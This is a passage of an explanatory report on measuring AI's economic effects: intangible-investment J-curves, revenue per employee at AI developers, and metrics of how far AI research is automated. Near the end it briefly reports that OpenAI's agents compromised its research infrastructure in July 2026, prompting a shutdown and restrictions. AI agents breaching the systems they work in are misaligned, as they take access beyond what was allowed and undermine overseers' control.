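A company whose AI project is failing pays people for work that brings in no sales, so its accounts may look just like those of a company that is building something valuable. The 2018 draft mentions Robert Gordon's explanation for weak productivity growth, which is that the promise of the new technologies is unfounded. He would also expect poor early figures. A dip in productivity should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of whether a transformation is coming.

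Still, the theory can be tested, partly by checking whether the amounts it requires are plausible. The draft estimated that slower US growth after 2010 left output in 2017 about $107 billion short. Companies' visible investment in AI was $26 billion to $39 billion in 2016. For AI to explain the whole shortfall, each dollar of that investment had to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of unmeasured investment. That is plausible given the estimates for computers, but $50 would not have been. According to the draft, AI was unlikely to explain much in earlier years because firms were investing so little in it.

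Hidden investment takes work, which leaves traces in job records, training budgets and consultants' bills. If a company's productivity fell but these records showed no unusual effort, the J-curve would be the wrong explanation.

The recovery also has to come within a reasonable time, because know-how that loses 40% of its value a year retains only 8% after five years. If companies stopped increasing their investment and five years later were still no more productive than similar companies that never invested, the know-how was probably not worth what it cost. A later section describes a study of US manufacturing by Kristina McElheran and colleagues that compares firms in this way.

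The theory has already failed to explain one disappointing figure. Measured US TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017, and many economists wondered whether unmeasured investment was the reason. In the draft's estimates that include this investment, growth fell from 2.53% to 0.85%, a larger slowdown. Assuming that each dollar of software needed more unmeasured investment in later years could shrink the slowdown again, but without independent evidence, that would be the kind of excuse critics object to.

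The draft suggests that a technology which generates no significant intangibles does not qualify as general-purpose, so a defender of its argument could reclassify any technology that broke the pattern. To prevent this, forecasters would have to say in advance which firms should recover, and by when.

Brynjolfsson co-authored every study of share prices and IT staff described here, as well as the work that proposed the J-curve. Using a separate approach, Corrado and colleagues also concluded that intangible investment is very large, but they did not test whether firms' productivity dips and then recovers.

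### Agents that build their own know-how

The length of the curve depends on how quickly firms can build know-how, and AI might make this much faster. *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) raises this possibility. The chapter assumes that transformative AI will arrive and examines how companies would change. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when it was published, though OpenAI did not support the work.

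In one model, a firm is a network of linked steps that turns inputs into products. Adding AI to an existing step can help, but a bottleneck further along often cancels the gain, so AI is best added near the end of the process. Larger gains require new routes through the network. The people who can design them have to stop doing other productive work, which causes the dip in the J-curve. Firms with long chains of steps have the most to rebuild, while new firms can avoid most of that work.

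Capturing know-how can be slow when people do it, as an example from the management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka shows. In 1985 engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita could not get a home bread machine to bake evenly. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, spent months as an apprentice to a hotel's head baker to learn how he stretched and twisted the dough. The team then needed another year to build the movement into the machine.

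An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, stores what it has learned in the numerical weights of a model. Copying the weights transfers the skill without anyone having to put it into words. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that if agents could also build up their own knowledge of how to coordinate, firms might accumulate intangible capital much faster than the many years it usually takes. They pose this as a research question and have no data on it yet.

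If they are right, the dip might be too small to see. If the firm in the worked example had needed one month instead of a year, it would have lost about $83,000 of output, less than 1% of its yearly total. If agents did the rebuilding on rented computers, no employees would leave their normal work, so revenue per employee would not fall. The cost would appear in the firm's AI bill and lower its value added. The investment would not show up in counts of IT staff either, because the firm would not have hired anyone. The ratio of AI spending to employee pay would then be a better sign that firms were building know-how.

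The later rise might also be smaller than the J-curve predicts. Chatterji and colleagues point out that when every company can rent the same intelligence, it becomes hard to profit from a good idea. If rivals copied each improvement within weeks, competition would pass most of the gain to customers through lower prices, and sales per employee could stay flat even at firms that were producing far more.

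Some of the delay has little to do with how fast a company can learn. The 2018 draft gives the example of a firm that must teach its customers to order online instead of in person, and agents may not be able to hurry customers much. Know-how may also go out of date sooner. In a 2019 paper, Tambe and colleagues found that IT-related intangible capital lost value at about the same rate as research and development for most of the period, but the loss seemed to be accelerating as AI spread. A firm that had to redesign its work for every new generation of models could spend years in the early part of the curve, even if each redesign took only a few weeks.

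## Company accounts: revenue per employee

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took in more than $6.6 million in revenue per employee in the twelve months to September 2026. Apple takes in about $2.5 million per employee. Figures as high as Anthropic's could be a sign that AI is replacing labour, but revenue per employee can rise for many other reasons, and some companies reached similar levels without modern AI.

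### AI developers and other technology companies

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, compares the revenue per employee of Anthropic and OpenAI with that of large listed technology companies. The comparison group consists of the software, semiconductor and hardware companies in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's biggest public companies. For Nvidia, Google, Apple and Meta, Epoch AI uses annual reports and also looks up each company's revenue and headcount at the time it went public. A young company like Anthropic is arguably more similar to Google in 2004 than to Google today.

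News about the AI developers' revenue comes out more often than news about their staff. Epoch therefore assumes that each workforce has kept growing at its average rate from the previous six months. If a company had 4,000 employees at the last report and had been growing by 5% a month, this method would give about 4,630 employees three months later.

Epoch describes both companies' revenue per employee as remarkably high, but says the figures are only approximate because a headcount published today may be months old. It also warns that normal levels vary by sector, with financial firms earning far more per employee than labour-intensive ones. Even a listed company's figure depends on the source. Nvidia's is $5.1 million using its annual report and $4.4 million using Forbes data.

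Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, or 8.6% a month. At that rate, dividing current revenue by a six-month-old headcount would overstate revenue per employee by more than 60%. SaaStr's *Anthropic only has 5000 employees*, a post on a blog for software companies, cites estimates of Anthropic's staff that range from 2,500 to 5,000. With annualized revenue of $30 billion, revenue per employee would be between $6 million and $12 million.

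Anthropic has since published its own numbers in an S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public in the United States. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results. Revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The $6.6 million in revenue per employee, up from $1.4 million a year before, comes from the same filing, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports.

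This figure is much more reliable than the earlier estimates, but it still depends on how it is calculated. Anthropic appears to have divided a year's revenue, about $35 billion, by the headcount on the last day. It had roughly 2,000 employees at the start of that year, judging by the previous year's figures. Dividing by the average of the two headcounts gives about $9.6 million per employee. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four and dividing by the final headcount gives $12.8 million.

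OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. It told investors that revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its headcount is much less certain. SaaStr's *It took Apple 42 years to reach 1 trillion* puts it at about 4,500. Ontargetish's *Anthropic hits $30B revenue with 5,000 staff*, an anonymous web page, mentions a plan for OpenAI to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026. Third-quarter headcount was probably between these two figures.

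| Company | Revenue used | Employees | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $35 billion, year to September 2026 | 5,300 | $6.6 million |
| Anthropic | $67.8 billion, third quarter × 4 | 5,300 | $12.8 million |
| OpenAI | $40 billion, third quarter × 4 | 4,500 to 8,000 | $5.0 million to $8.9 million |
| Nvidia (Epoch AI) | annual report | annual report | $5.1 million |
| Apple (SaaStr) | $416 billion | 164,000 | $2.5 million |
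| Alphabet, Google's parent (SaaStr) | $403 billion | 190,820 | $2.1 million |

Both AI developers are clearly well above Apple and Alphabet. Whether OpenAI is above Nvidia depends on a headcount that outsiders do not know.

### Start-ups and older companies

Very small companies with very large sales would be a more striking sign of AI replacing labour, but reliable figures for them are scarce because private American companies do not have to publish accounts. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had about $200 million of sales in 2023 and around 40 employees, according to press reports, or about $5 million per employee. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, reportedly reached $100 million of annualized revenue around the start of 2025 with a few dozen people. Neither company has published audited accounts.

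Rankings of AI companies can be badly wrong. DirectIndustry (2025) published one that lists Anthropic's revenue as $87 million, or $66,900 per employee. Anthropic's own figure for the year to September 2025 was about twenty times as high. The ranking also lists Copilot as the top company, although Copilot is a Microsoft product.

Some companies that owe little to AI have higher revenue per employee than Anthropic. lzwjava's AI-generated list, *Highest Revenue Per Employee Leaders*, puts OnlyFans, a site where subscribers pay performers, at $37.6 million. That is probably too high, but the company's 2023 accounts show revenue of about $1.3 billion and 42 employees, or about $31 million each. The ratio is high because the performers, who do most of the work, are not counted as employees.

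The oil refiner Valero had sales of about $108 billion in 2019 and about 10,200 employees, or $10.6 million per employee. However, it spent about $96 billion of this revenue on crude oil and other materials, which left less than $1.2 million per employee before other purchases.

### Splitting the ratio in two

A simple identity separates what a company's own staff add from what it buys in:

revenue / employees = (value added / employees) × (revenue / value added)

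Revenue per employee equals value added per employee, which is labour productivity, multiplied by the ratio of revenue to value added. This ratio is higher when a company buys a larger share of what it sells from other firms. For Valero in 2019, it was at least 9. An increase in either factor raises revenue per employee, but only an increase in value added per employee could mean that the staff have become more productive.

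Suppose a firm has revenue of $10 million, 20 employees and $2 million of purchases. It then replaces 10 employees with a $1.5 million contract, and sales stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 million | $10 million |
| Employees | 20 | 10 |
| Purchases | $2 million | $3.5 million |
| Value added | $8 million | $6.5 million |
| Revenue per employee | $0.50 million | $1.00 million |
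| Value added per employee | $0.40 million | $0.65 million |
| Revenue / value added | 1.25 | 1.54 |

Revenue per employee doubles. Value added per employee rises by 63%, so it is a better measure here but still unreliable. It rises whenever the contract costs less per departing employee than the firm's average value added per employee. Here the contract costs $150,000 for each of the ten departing employees, and average value added per employee was $400,000 before they left. At the translation agency described earlier, both amounts were $120,000, so value added per employee did not change.

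The accounts look the same whether the contract buys the work of ten people at another company or the use of an AI model. To tell the difference, an analyst would have to trace the firm's payments to its suppliers and count their workers too. The firm and its new suppliers together still produce $8 million of value added. If the contractor employs ten people for the work, 20 people produce that total, and value added per person is $0.40 million, as before. If AI does the work and the suppliers need only two people, 12 people produce the $8 million, or $0.67 million each. National statistics don't need this adjustment because they already include the suppliers' workers.

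Outsourcing on this scale was common before AI. In 2019 Google had about 121,000 temporary and contract workers, more than its 102,000 employees. Counting them would have cut its revenue per worker by more than half.

### What Anthropic's staff add

The filing makes it possible to apply the identity roughly to Anthropic. The company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. According to EconoTimes, it spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on personnel. Subtracting the computing costs from revenue leaves $7.3 billion. If Anthropic rented nearly all its computers, its value added was at most roughly that amount.

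Another way to calculate value added is to add up the revenue that doesn't go to suppliers, which is mainly personnel costs, operating profit and depreciation. Anthropic's personnel costs minus its operating loss of $693 million come to about $2.5 billion. Its value added is higher than that, because this sum leaves out depreciation.

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $6.1 million per employee, based on the September headcount, while its value added was between $0.9 million and $2.8 million per employee. Much of its high revenue per employee therefore comes from the computing power it buys. Counting the computing used to train future models as investment would raise value added, possibly by a lot.

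Net profit would be a poor substitute. Anthropic's net loss in the same six months was $80.7 billion, more than a hundred times its operating loss. Its net loss in the third quarter was $23.3 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes most of that to an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that can convert into shares.

Computing costs are also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing fell from about $1.82 in the first half of the year to about $1.70 in the third quarter, while its revenue per employee rose rapidly. The decline may reflect higher prices rather than less efficient use of computers, because $5 billion of the third-quarter spending was on short-term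 contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones.

Owning computers instead of renting them would change value added as well. If the firm in the worked example replaced its $1.5 million yearly contract with $4.5 million of equipment that lasted three years, its purchases from suppliers would stay at $2 million. Value added per employee would be $0.80 million rather than $0.65 million, although the machines did the same work. Subtracting $1.5 million a year for depreciation restores the lower figure. Anthropic now plans to move from short-term contracts to its own dedicated infrastructure, and has about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Comparisons of its value added over time will need this adjustment.

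### Prices and demand

If a company raises its prices by 20% and its sales volume and headcount stay the same, its revenue per employee rises by 20%. Between 2019 and 2022 Valero's figure rose from $10.6 million to about $18 million, mainly because fuel had become more expensive. Dividing revenue by a price index for the industry removes most of this effect.

AI prices often fall, so revenue growth can understate growth in the use of AI. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. If customers had used the models just as much without the cuts, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. A price index to correct for this would also have to account for new models doing more than the ones they replace, which is hard to express as a price.

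Sudden demand can lift the ratio even further, because companies cannot hire as quickly as orders arrive. The vaccine maker Moderna had revenue of about $0.6 million per employee in 2020. In 2021, when it was selling a Covid-19 vaccine, the figure rose to $6.8 million, slightly more than Anthropic's recent figure. By 2023, demand had fallen, the workforce had doubled, and the ratio was down to about $1.2 million. The 2021 peak came from an extremely valuable product and was not evidence that Moderna could do without labour.

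Slower demand can lower a company's revenue per employee even if AI has not become worse at replacing workers. OpenAI's recent results show this effect. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Unless the company stopped hiring, its revenue per employee fell.

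### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

In early September 2026 OpenAI said it was on track to exceed $40 billion of annualized revenue. Later that month Axios and other outlets put the figure at about $70 billion. On 8 October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected it to $50 billion. The higher figure came from an attempt to give investors a number they could compare with Anthropic's, so the correction did not mean that OpenAI's business had shrunk by $20 billion.

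Anthropic and OpenAI record sales through partners differently. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, which is called gross booking. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only the share it keeps, which is called net booking. Under US accounting rules, the choice depends largely on which company controls the service and is responsible for delivering it. Accounting professor Francine McKenna, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says two companies with the same business model can reach different answers.

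At a headcount of 4,500, OpenAI's annualized revenue per employee would be $15.6 million using gross revenue and $11.1 million using net revenue. The choice between gross and net matters less for Anthropic. According to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic pays partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and these sales made up half of its revenue last year. Subtracting those payments would therefore reduce Anthropic's total revenue by about 8%, which is consistent with the 6 to 10% that a source familiar with its finances gave Axios.

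It is unclear why switching methods changes OpenAI's revenue by 40% and Anthropic's by less than 10%. OpenAI may keep a much smaller share of each partner sale, but the published reports are not enough to confirm this.

Unlike revenue, value added doesn't depend on whether a company books sales gross or net of commissions. A $100 sale with a $16 commission produces $100 of revenue and $16 of purchases under gross booking, or $84 of revenue and no purchases under net booking, so value added is $84 in both cases.

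The correction also shows the weakness of annualized revenue, which is often one month's sales multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $65 billion in July, but the company took in about $35 billion in the year to September. Annualized revenue responds sooner to changes in sales, which is useful for an early warning, but it can make a single unusual month look like a change in the yearly total.

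### Selling AI and using it

Even if measured perfectly, revenue per employee at Anthropic or OpenAI would mostly reflect how much other companies spend on AI. That is important, but whether AI is replacing labour is a different question. By September 2026, about 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million with Anthropic over twelve months, and more than 1,900 had each spent over $1 million. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, according to Rijo, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

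That is strong evidence that businesses are using more AI, but it does not show how much work they got for their money, and $10 million is a small amount for a company with a payroll in the billions. If AI were replacing labour widely, revenue per employee should also rise at the companies buying it, including insurers, retailers and manufacturers that sell no AI themselves.

Anthropic does not appear to be replacing its staff with AI. Its workforce grew more than fivefold in 21 months, and its personnel costs in the first half of 2026 were nearly six times those of a year earlier. It might well have needed even more people without AI, but the accounts don't show whether it would have. Records of how its researchers work, which the next section covers, are more useful for judging this.

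### Counting AI together with staff

Since AI can do the work of employees, one response is to include it in the headcount. *Organizing Intelligence*, the Google DeepMind paper discussed earlier, models a firm's size as the total of the people it employs and the machines it rents. Imas and colleagues use this definition to study how firms grow and compete. They do not apply it to real company accounts, but the idea carries over easily.

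In one numerical example, a firm combines people with copies of an AI model, and the AI's skill at two tasks gradually rises from 3 to 3.4. The number of specialists the firm employs falls steadily from 4.58, reaching zero when the skill is about 3.30. (The model allows fractions of a person.) This 10% improvement in AI makes revenue per employee rise without limit, and the ratio is undefined once the firm has no employees. Output per member of the firm, counting both people and AI copies, remains meaningful throughout.

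Real companies have to decide what counts as one AI worker. Counting copies works poorly because a company can often split the same job among ten agents or a thousand. Counting each AI system as the number of people it replaces would also fail. In the worked example, the firm would always have 20 workers, however cheap the AI became, so the ratio would stay the same even during a transformation.

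A more useful method is to convert spending into workers at a fixed wage. If w is the average pay of an employee in a chosen base year, and A is the yearly spending on AI, the ratio becomes

revenue / (employees + A / w)

With w at $150,000, a $1.5 million AI contract counts as ten workers, so the firm has 20 workers before and after the change and its revenue per worker stays at $0.50 million. If the price of the same AI falls to $300,000 a year, the AI counts as two workers and revenue per worker rises to $0.83 million.

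Multiplying the top and bottom by w shows what this measures:

revenue / (employees + A / w) = w × revenue / (w × employees + A)

Apart from the constant w, the ratio is revenue per dollar spent on staff and AI together, with staff valued at base-year pay. It rises when a company earns more revenue for that money, but not merely because the company shifts spending from payroll to AI.

### The version worth watching

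Counting AI with staff still leaves some of the other problems. Valero would still look extraordinarily productive because its revenue includes the cost of crude oil. A company could also replace employees with human contractors and appear to have become more efficient. A version that deals with both is

(revenue − purchases other than AI and contract labour) / (employees + contract workers + A / w)

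with revenue and purchases adjusted for price changes, and A including depreciation on any AI equipment the company owns. For the firm in the example, the top is $8 million both before and after the change. If the contract buys the work of ten people, the bottom stays at 20 and the result stays at $0.40 million, even if the contractors are cheap. If it buys AI for $1.5 million, the result is also $0.40 million. If the AI costs $300,000, the result is $0.67 million, and the increase reflects a real saving in labour.

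Part of this saving could be temporary. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's adjusted losses grew in the third quarter. If AI developers charge less than their services cost to provide, investors are subsidizing some of the customers' apparent gains, much as investors subsidized cheap goods during the dot-com boom.

Booming demand can still raise this ratio. The best safeguard against misreading such a rise is to compare companies that use a lot of AI with similar companies that do not, as the statistical studies in a later section do. A sustained rise across many industries that use AI but do not sell it would also be hard to explain by outsourcing, bookkeeping or a single popular product.

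The usual measure of revenue per employee does not work as a warning by itself, and the striking figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are weak evidence that AI is replacing labour. The adjusted version is much better, but for now outsiders can seldom calculate it, because listed US companies must report how many people they employ but not how many contractors they use or how much they spend on AI. Surveys of executives provide some of the missing information.

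A change in US accounting rules will make it a little easier to estimate listed companies' value added. For financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, these companies must disclose how much of their main expenses went on employee pay. Adding this to operating profit and depreciation gives a reasonable estimate. Most companies will publish their first annual figures under the new rules in early 2028. The rules will not require them to report AI spending separately.

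## Records inside AI developers: how much research is automated

Company accounts cannot show how much of a firm's research AI does. Staff surveys, time records and logs of AI use come closer, and the companies that develop AI are the first place to look for them. Researchers at these companies get the newest models first and know which jobs suit them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosted in July 2025. An employee of one such company described using internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have built alone.

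Faster AI research would also bring forward AI's other possible effects. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds still better systems. Shortages of computing power or data, or tasks that are hard to automate, could slow the loop.

### What "share of research automated" can mean

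The 50% threshold for automated AI research proposed in the RAND report is hard to apply because it could be a share of code, working hours, tasks, spending or decisions.

The share of research time that is automated can differ widely from the share of important work that is automated, because the most important research work is not the most time-consuming. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Their descriptions suggest that forming hypotheses and planning are vital but take relatively little of a project's time, while coding and debugging take much more.

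Suppose a project used to take people 1,000 hours: 600 writing code, 200 running experiments, 150 analysing results and 50 deciding what to try. Staff cost $100 an hour, and the experiments use $100,000 of computing. AI agents then start doing 90% of the coding, half of the work of running experiments and a fifth of the analysis, at a cost of $17,000.

| Meaning | What agents do | Share automated |
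|---|---|---|
| Code | 540 of 600 hours of coding | 90% |
| Hours | 670 of the original 1,000 | 67% |
| Tasks | 8 of 20 kinds of task without help | 40% |
| Spending | $17,000 of $150,000 | 11% |
| Decisions | none | 0% |

The project is past the 50% mark on two of these measures and short of it on the other three.

Agents may also do work that nobody would have paid a person to do. If agents spent another 1,000 hours on such work, their share of all hours would rise from 67% to 84%, but the project would finish no sooner. Such work is common. In Anthropic's *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), employees said that they used Claude in 60% of their work and that 27% of that assisted work would not have been done otherwise. Most said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work.

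### A list of research tasks

Counting tasks requires a list of them. For most occupations economists use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US jobs, but its entry closest to an AI researcher contains items as vague as analysing problems "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list for AI developers. It has more than sixty tasks in six categories:

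- deciding what to work on
- designing ideas and specifications
- building code and datasets
- running training, tests and hardware
- analysing results
- communicating them

Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 2, AI speeds up parts of a task while a person directs most of the work. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result.

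The current ratings are Epoch AI's own judgement, which it calls quite subjective. A simple count of highly rated tasks would also give writing a summary memo the same weight as choosing which training method to scale up, even though AI systems that communicate in other ways might never need the memo. The list is probably more useful for showing where automation is happening than for producing a single percentage.

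### Records that companies could keep

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics, some of which measure how automation affects safety and human oversight. Six of the metrics that help show how far automation has gone use records or surveys from inside AI companies.

| Record | Sign of more automation | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | researchers report larger gains from AI | high |
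| Researchers' time | less time on research tasks, more on directing and checking AI | moderate |
| Headcount | fewer researchers | moderate to high |
| Split of computing | more goes to the company's own agents | moderate to high |
| Computing as a share of research spending | the share rises | high |
| AI's part in major decisions | staff adopt its recommendations with little change | low to moderate |

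Surveys cost little, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but matters little to the project. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew of its earlier finding that people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points. AI developers' surveys of their staff have often been tiny, with fewer than 20 respondents for two recent Claude models. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and prioritizing surveys of managers or productivity researchers over those of individual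 staff.

Controlled trials should be more reliable, but they have become difficult to run. In a trial that METR (2026) began in late 2025, one developer admitted to holding back tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours without it. A trial without such tasks will probably understate the benefit of AI.

Records of how researchers spend their time avoid some of this guesswork. Chan and colleagues suggest using software to classify what is on a researcher's screen. A shift from writing code to reviewing AI-written code would be strong evidence of automation. But the software would miss time spent thinking away from the computer, and employees may object to being watched. Time use can also change because the company has new priorities.

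Headcount is easy to obtain, but it could be misleading until very late in the automation of research. While some tasks still require people, AI can make each researcher more valuable, and a company may respond by hiring more. The fivefold growth in Anthropic's workforce is therefore compatible with a lot of automation or very little. Toner and colleagues suggest looking at the mix of jobs. A company that dismissed junior engineers while hiring research scientists would seem to expect AI to take over engineering first. Even a shift in the mix could come too late to serve as a warning, since a company might stop relying on its staff well before it changed its hiring.

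The most informative computing measure compares how much computing a company uses to run AI for its own staff with how much it uses to run AI for customers. Company growth could explain a doubling in both, but automation is a more likely explanation if only internal use doubles. Companies already track computing closely to control costs, but they are reluctant to share the figures. In 2024, many leading developers stopped disclosing how much computing they used for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.

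The spending metric is

computing costs for research / total research spending × 100%

In the worked example, capital's share rises from 50% to 78% because the company pays for fewer hours of human work and adds the cost of agents. But it would rise by as much if the company automated nothing and increased its spending on experiments from $100,000 to about $355,000. Besiroglu and colleagues found that capital's share was already rising by 2023, when AI could do little research by itself. Chan and colleagues recommend combining this metric with the split of computing, which would help separate spending on agents from spending on bigger training runs.

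AI's role in decisions is the hardest to measure. A company could attach a short questionnaire to its approvals for large training runs and product releases, asking whether AI proposed the options, analysed them or made the recommendation that staff adopted. Researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and the answers would reveal company strategy. But this is the only one of the six measures that directly covers the work in the last row of the earlier table.

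Toner and colleagues' list of seven signs inside companies overlaps with these metrics but has different priorities. They rate researchers' impressions and measurements of technical progress as both especially valuable and especially easy to collect. One such measurement is how much computing a developer needs to train a model to a fixed level of performance. They also rate the size and difficulty of the tasks that researchers delegate to AI as especially valuable, and the gap between a company's internal and public models as especially easy to collect. The other three signs, which receive neither rating, are the division of research spending, hiring patterns, and whether people keep finding new tasks that AI cannot do. Chan and colleagues, however, recommend headcount and spending as relatively straightforward places to start. Spending records are easier to compare between companies, but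 the tasks that researchers delegate show more directly what AI is doing.

### What OpenAI disclosed

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published unusually detailed records of how much of its research is automated in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern by that month. It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

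By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time staff worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 workdays is 24.8 hours of running time per human workday, spread over agents that work in parallel. The total includes the running time of agents that other agents started.

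The median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the top 10% were each using more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including project managers and people who build infrastructure. Willison (2026), in *Research acceleration*, reads OpenAI's chart as showing a median close to zero in February and about $150 in June, followed by a steep climb from late July. He guesses that staff had gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

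Staff also ran more experiments. The number per person running them reached its highest level in August since tracking began in January 2025.

OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to sort the text and code that its agents produced. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Fewer researchers were posting in a main internal technical support channel, and one team had stopped holding help sessions. High-level planning remained a "minimal fraction" of what the agents produced.

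Between January and July, agents generally became more successful at tasks of several lengths, measured by how long a person would need. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI published an update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by then agents were finishing 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegated to them. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds that they did so without human help, and that the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

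### What these figures can support

In OpenAI's records, the automated share of research varies widely with how it is measured. Agents did 76% of the work measured in hours, or 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays. If a researcher costs $2,000 a day, the median researcher's agents accounted for about 23% of the combined cost of person and AI. Agents did almost none of the high-level planning. The 50% threshold would have triggered a warning in the summer of 2026 if applied to hours, but none if applied to decisions.

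The figure based on hours is the weakest because agents' total running time includes failed attempts and can grow when a company just splits the same job among more agents. METR (2026) tested what spending on agents achieves in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people need about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% improvement. The best agents were better value than people for small budgets, but in runs that cost more than $10,000, people became better value by the time spending reached $3,000. Two older models seemed to make progress, but METR found no improvement when it checked their final versions. Newer models would probably do better. The test covers only agents working alone, so it doesn't measure how much they help a researcher who directs them.

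The success rates cover only the tasks that researchers choose to delegate. The 46% in the November update is therefore a share of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks, not of all such tasks or of all research. Suppose staff have 100 of these tasks, delegate the 40 easiest and see agents finish 80% of them. Agents have then completed 32 tasks. If staff later delegate 80 tasks and agents finish 60% of them, the total rises to 48. Automation has increased by half, although the success rate has fallen. In the September report, OpenAI also used an AI system to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may well be the more open-ended ones. Giving agents a fixed sample of real research tasks every few months would be more informative.

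More experiments per person could simply reflect more computers:

experiments per person = computing per person / computing per experiment

If computing per researcher doubles and experiments stay the same size, each researcher can run twice as many experiments without help from AI. OpenAI acknowledges that its available computing has grown significantly since 2025.

The record month for experiments also came while OpenAI was restricting training. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tight restrictions. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, fell sharply. A further restriction on 7 August cut the computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59% in a week, but researchers used the freed machines for other models, which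 offset about 85% of the loss. Activity per researcher can evidently reach a record while a company restricts work on its most advanced model.

### The work that remains

Even perfect measurements of automation would not show how fast research is moving, because the slowest remaining step limits the whole process. Suppose a ten-week project consists of six weeks of human work and four weeks of waiting for experiments to finish. If agents did two thirds of the human work almost instantly, the project would take six weeks, which is 1.7 times as fast. If they did all of it, the project would still take four weeks.

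Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, who expected a limit of this kind. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The researchers thought that even with 900 times as much mental labour, computing for experiments would probably be a bottleneck.

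For the labour part of a project, the greatest possible speed-up is

maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − share automated)

where the share is the fraction of the original working time that agents take over. At 90% the maximum is 10, and at 99% it is 100. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Chan and colleagues draw the awkward conclusion that automating the last human task could greatly accelerate progress while barely moving the metrics. A chart of hours would look almost flat during the most important change. That task might well be choosing a research direction, which is why the tiny share of planning in OpenAI's data is worth following closely, even though a count of words and code is a crude measure of it. A few sentences could settle the direction of a month's work.

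People could also keep finding new tasks that AI cannot do, as some participants in the CSET workshop expected. The automated share of research would then stay high for years without runaway growth. Toner and colleagues doubt that such data can settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away contrary evidence. Someone who expects rapid progress can call a bottleneck temporary, and a sceptic can say that AI has automated only the easy tasks.

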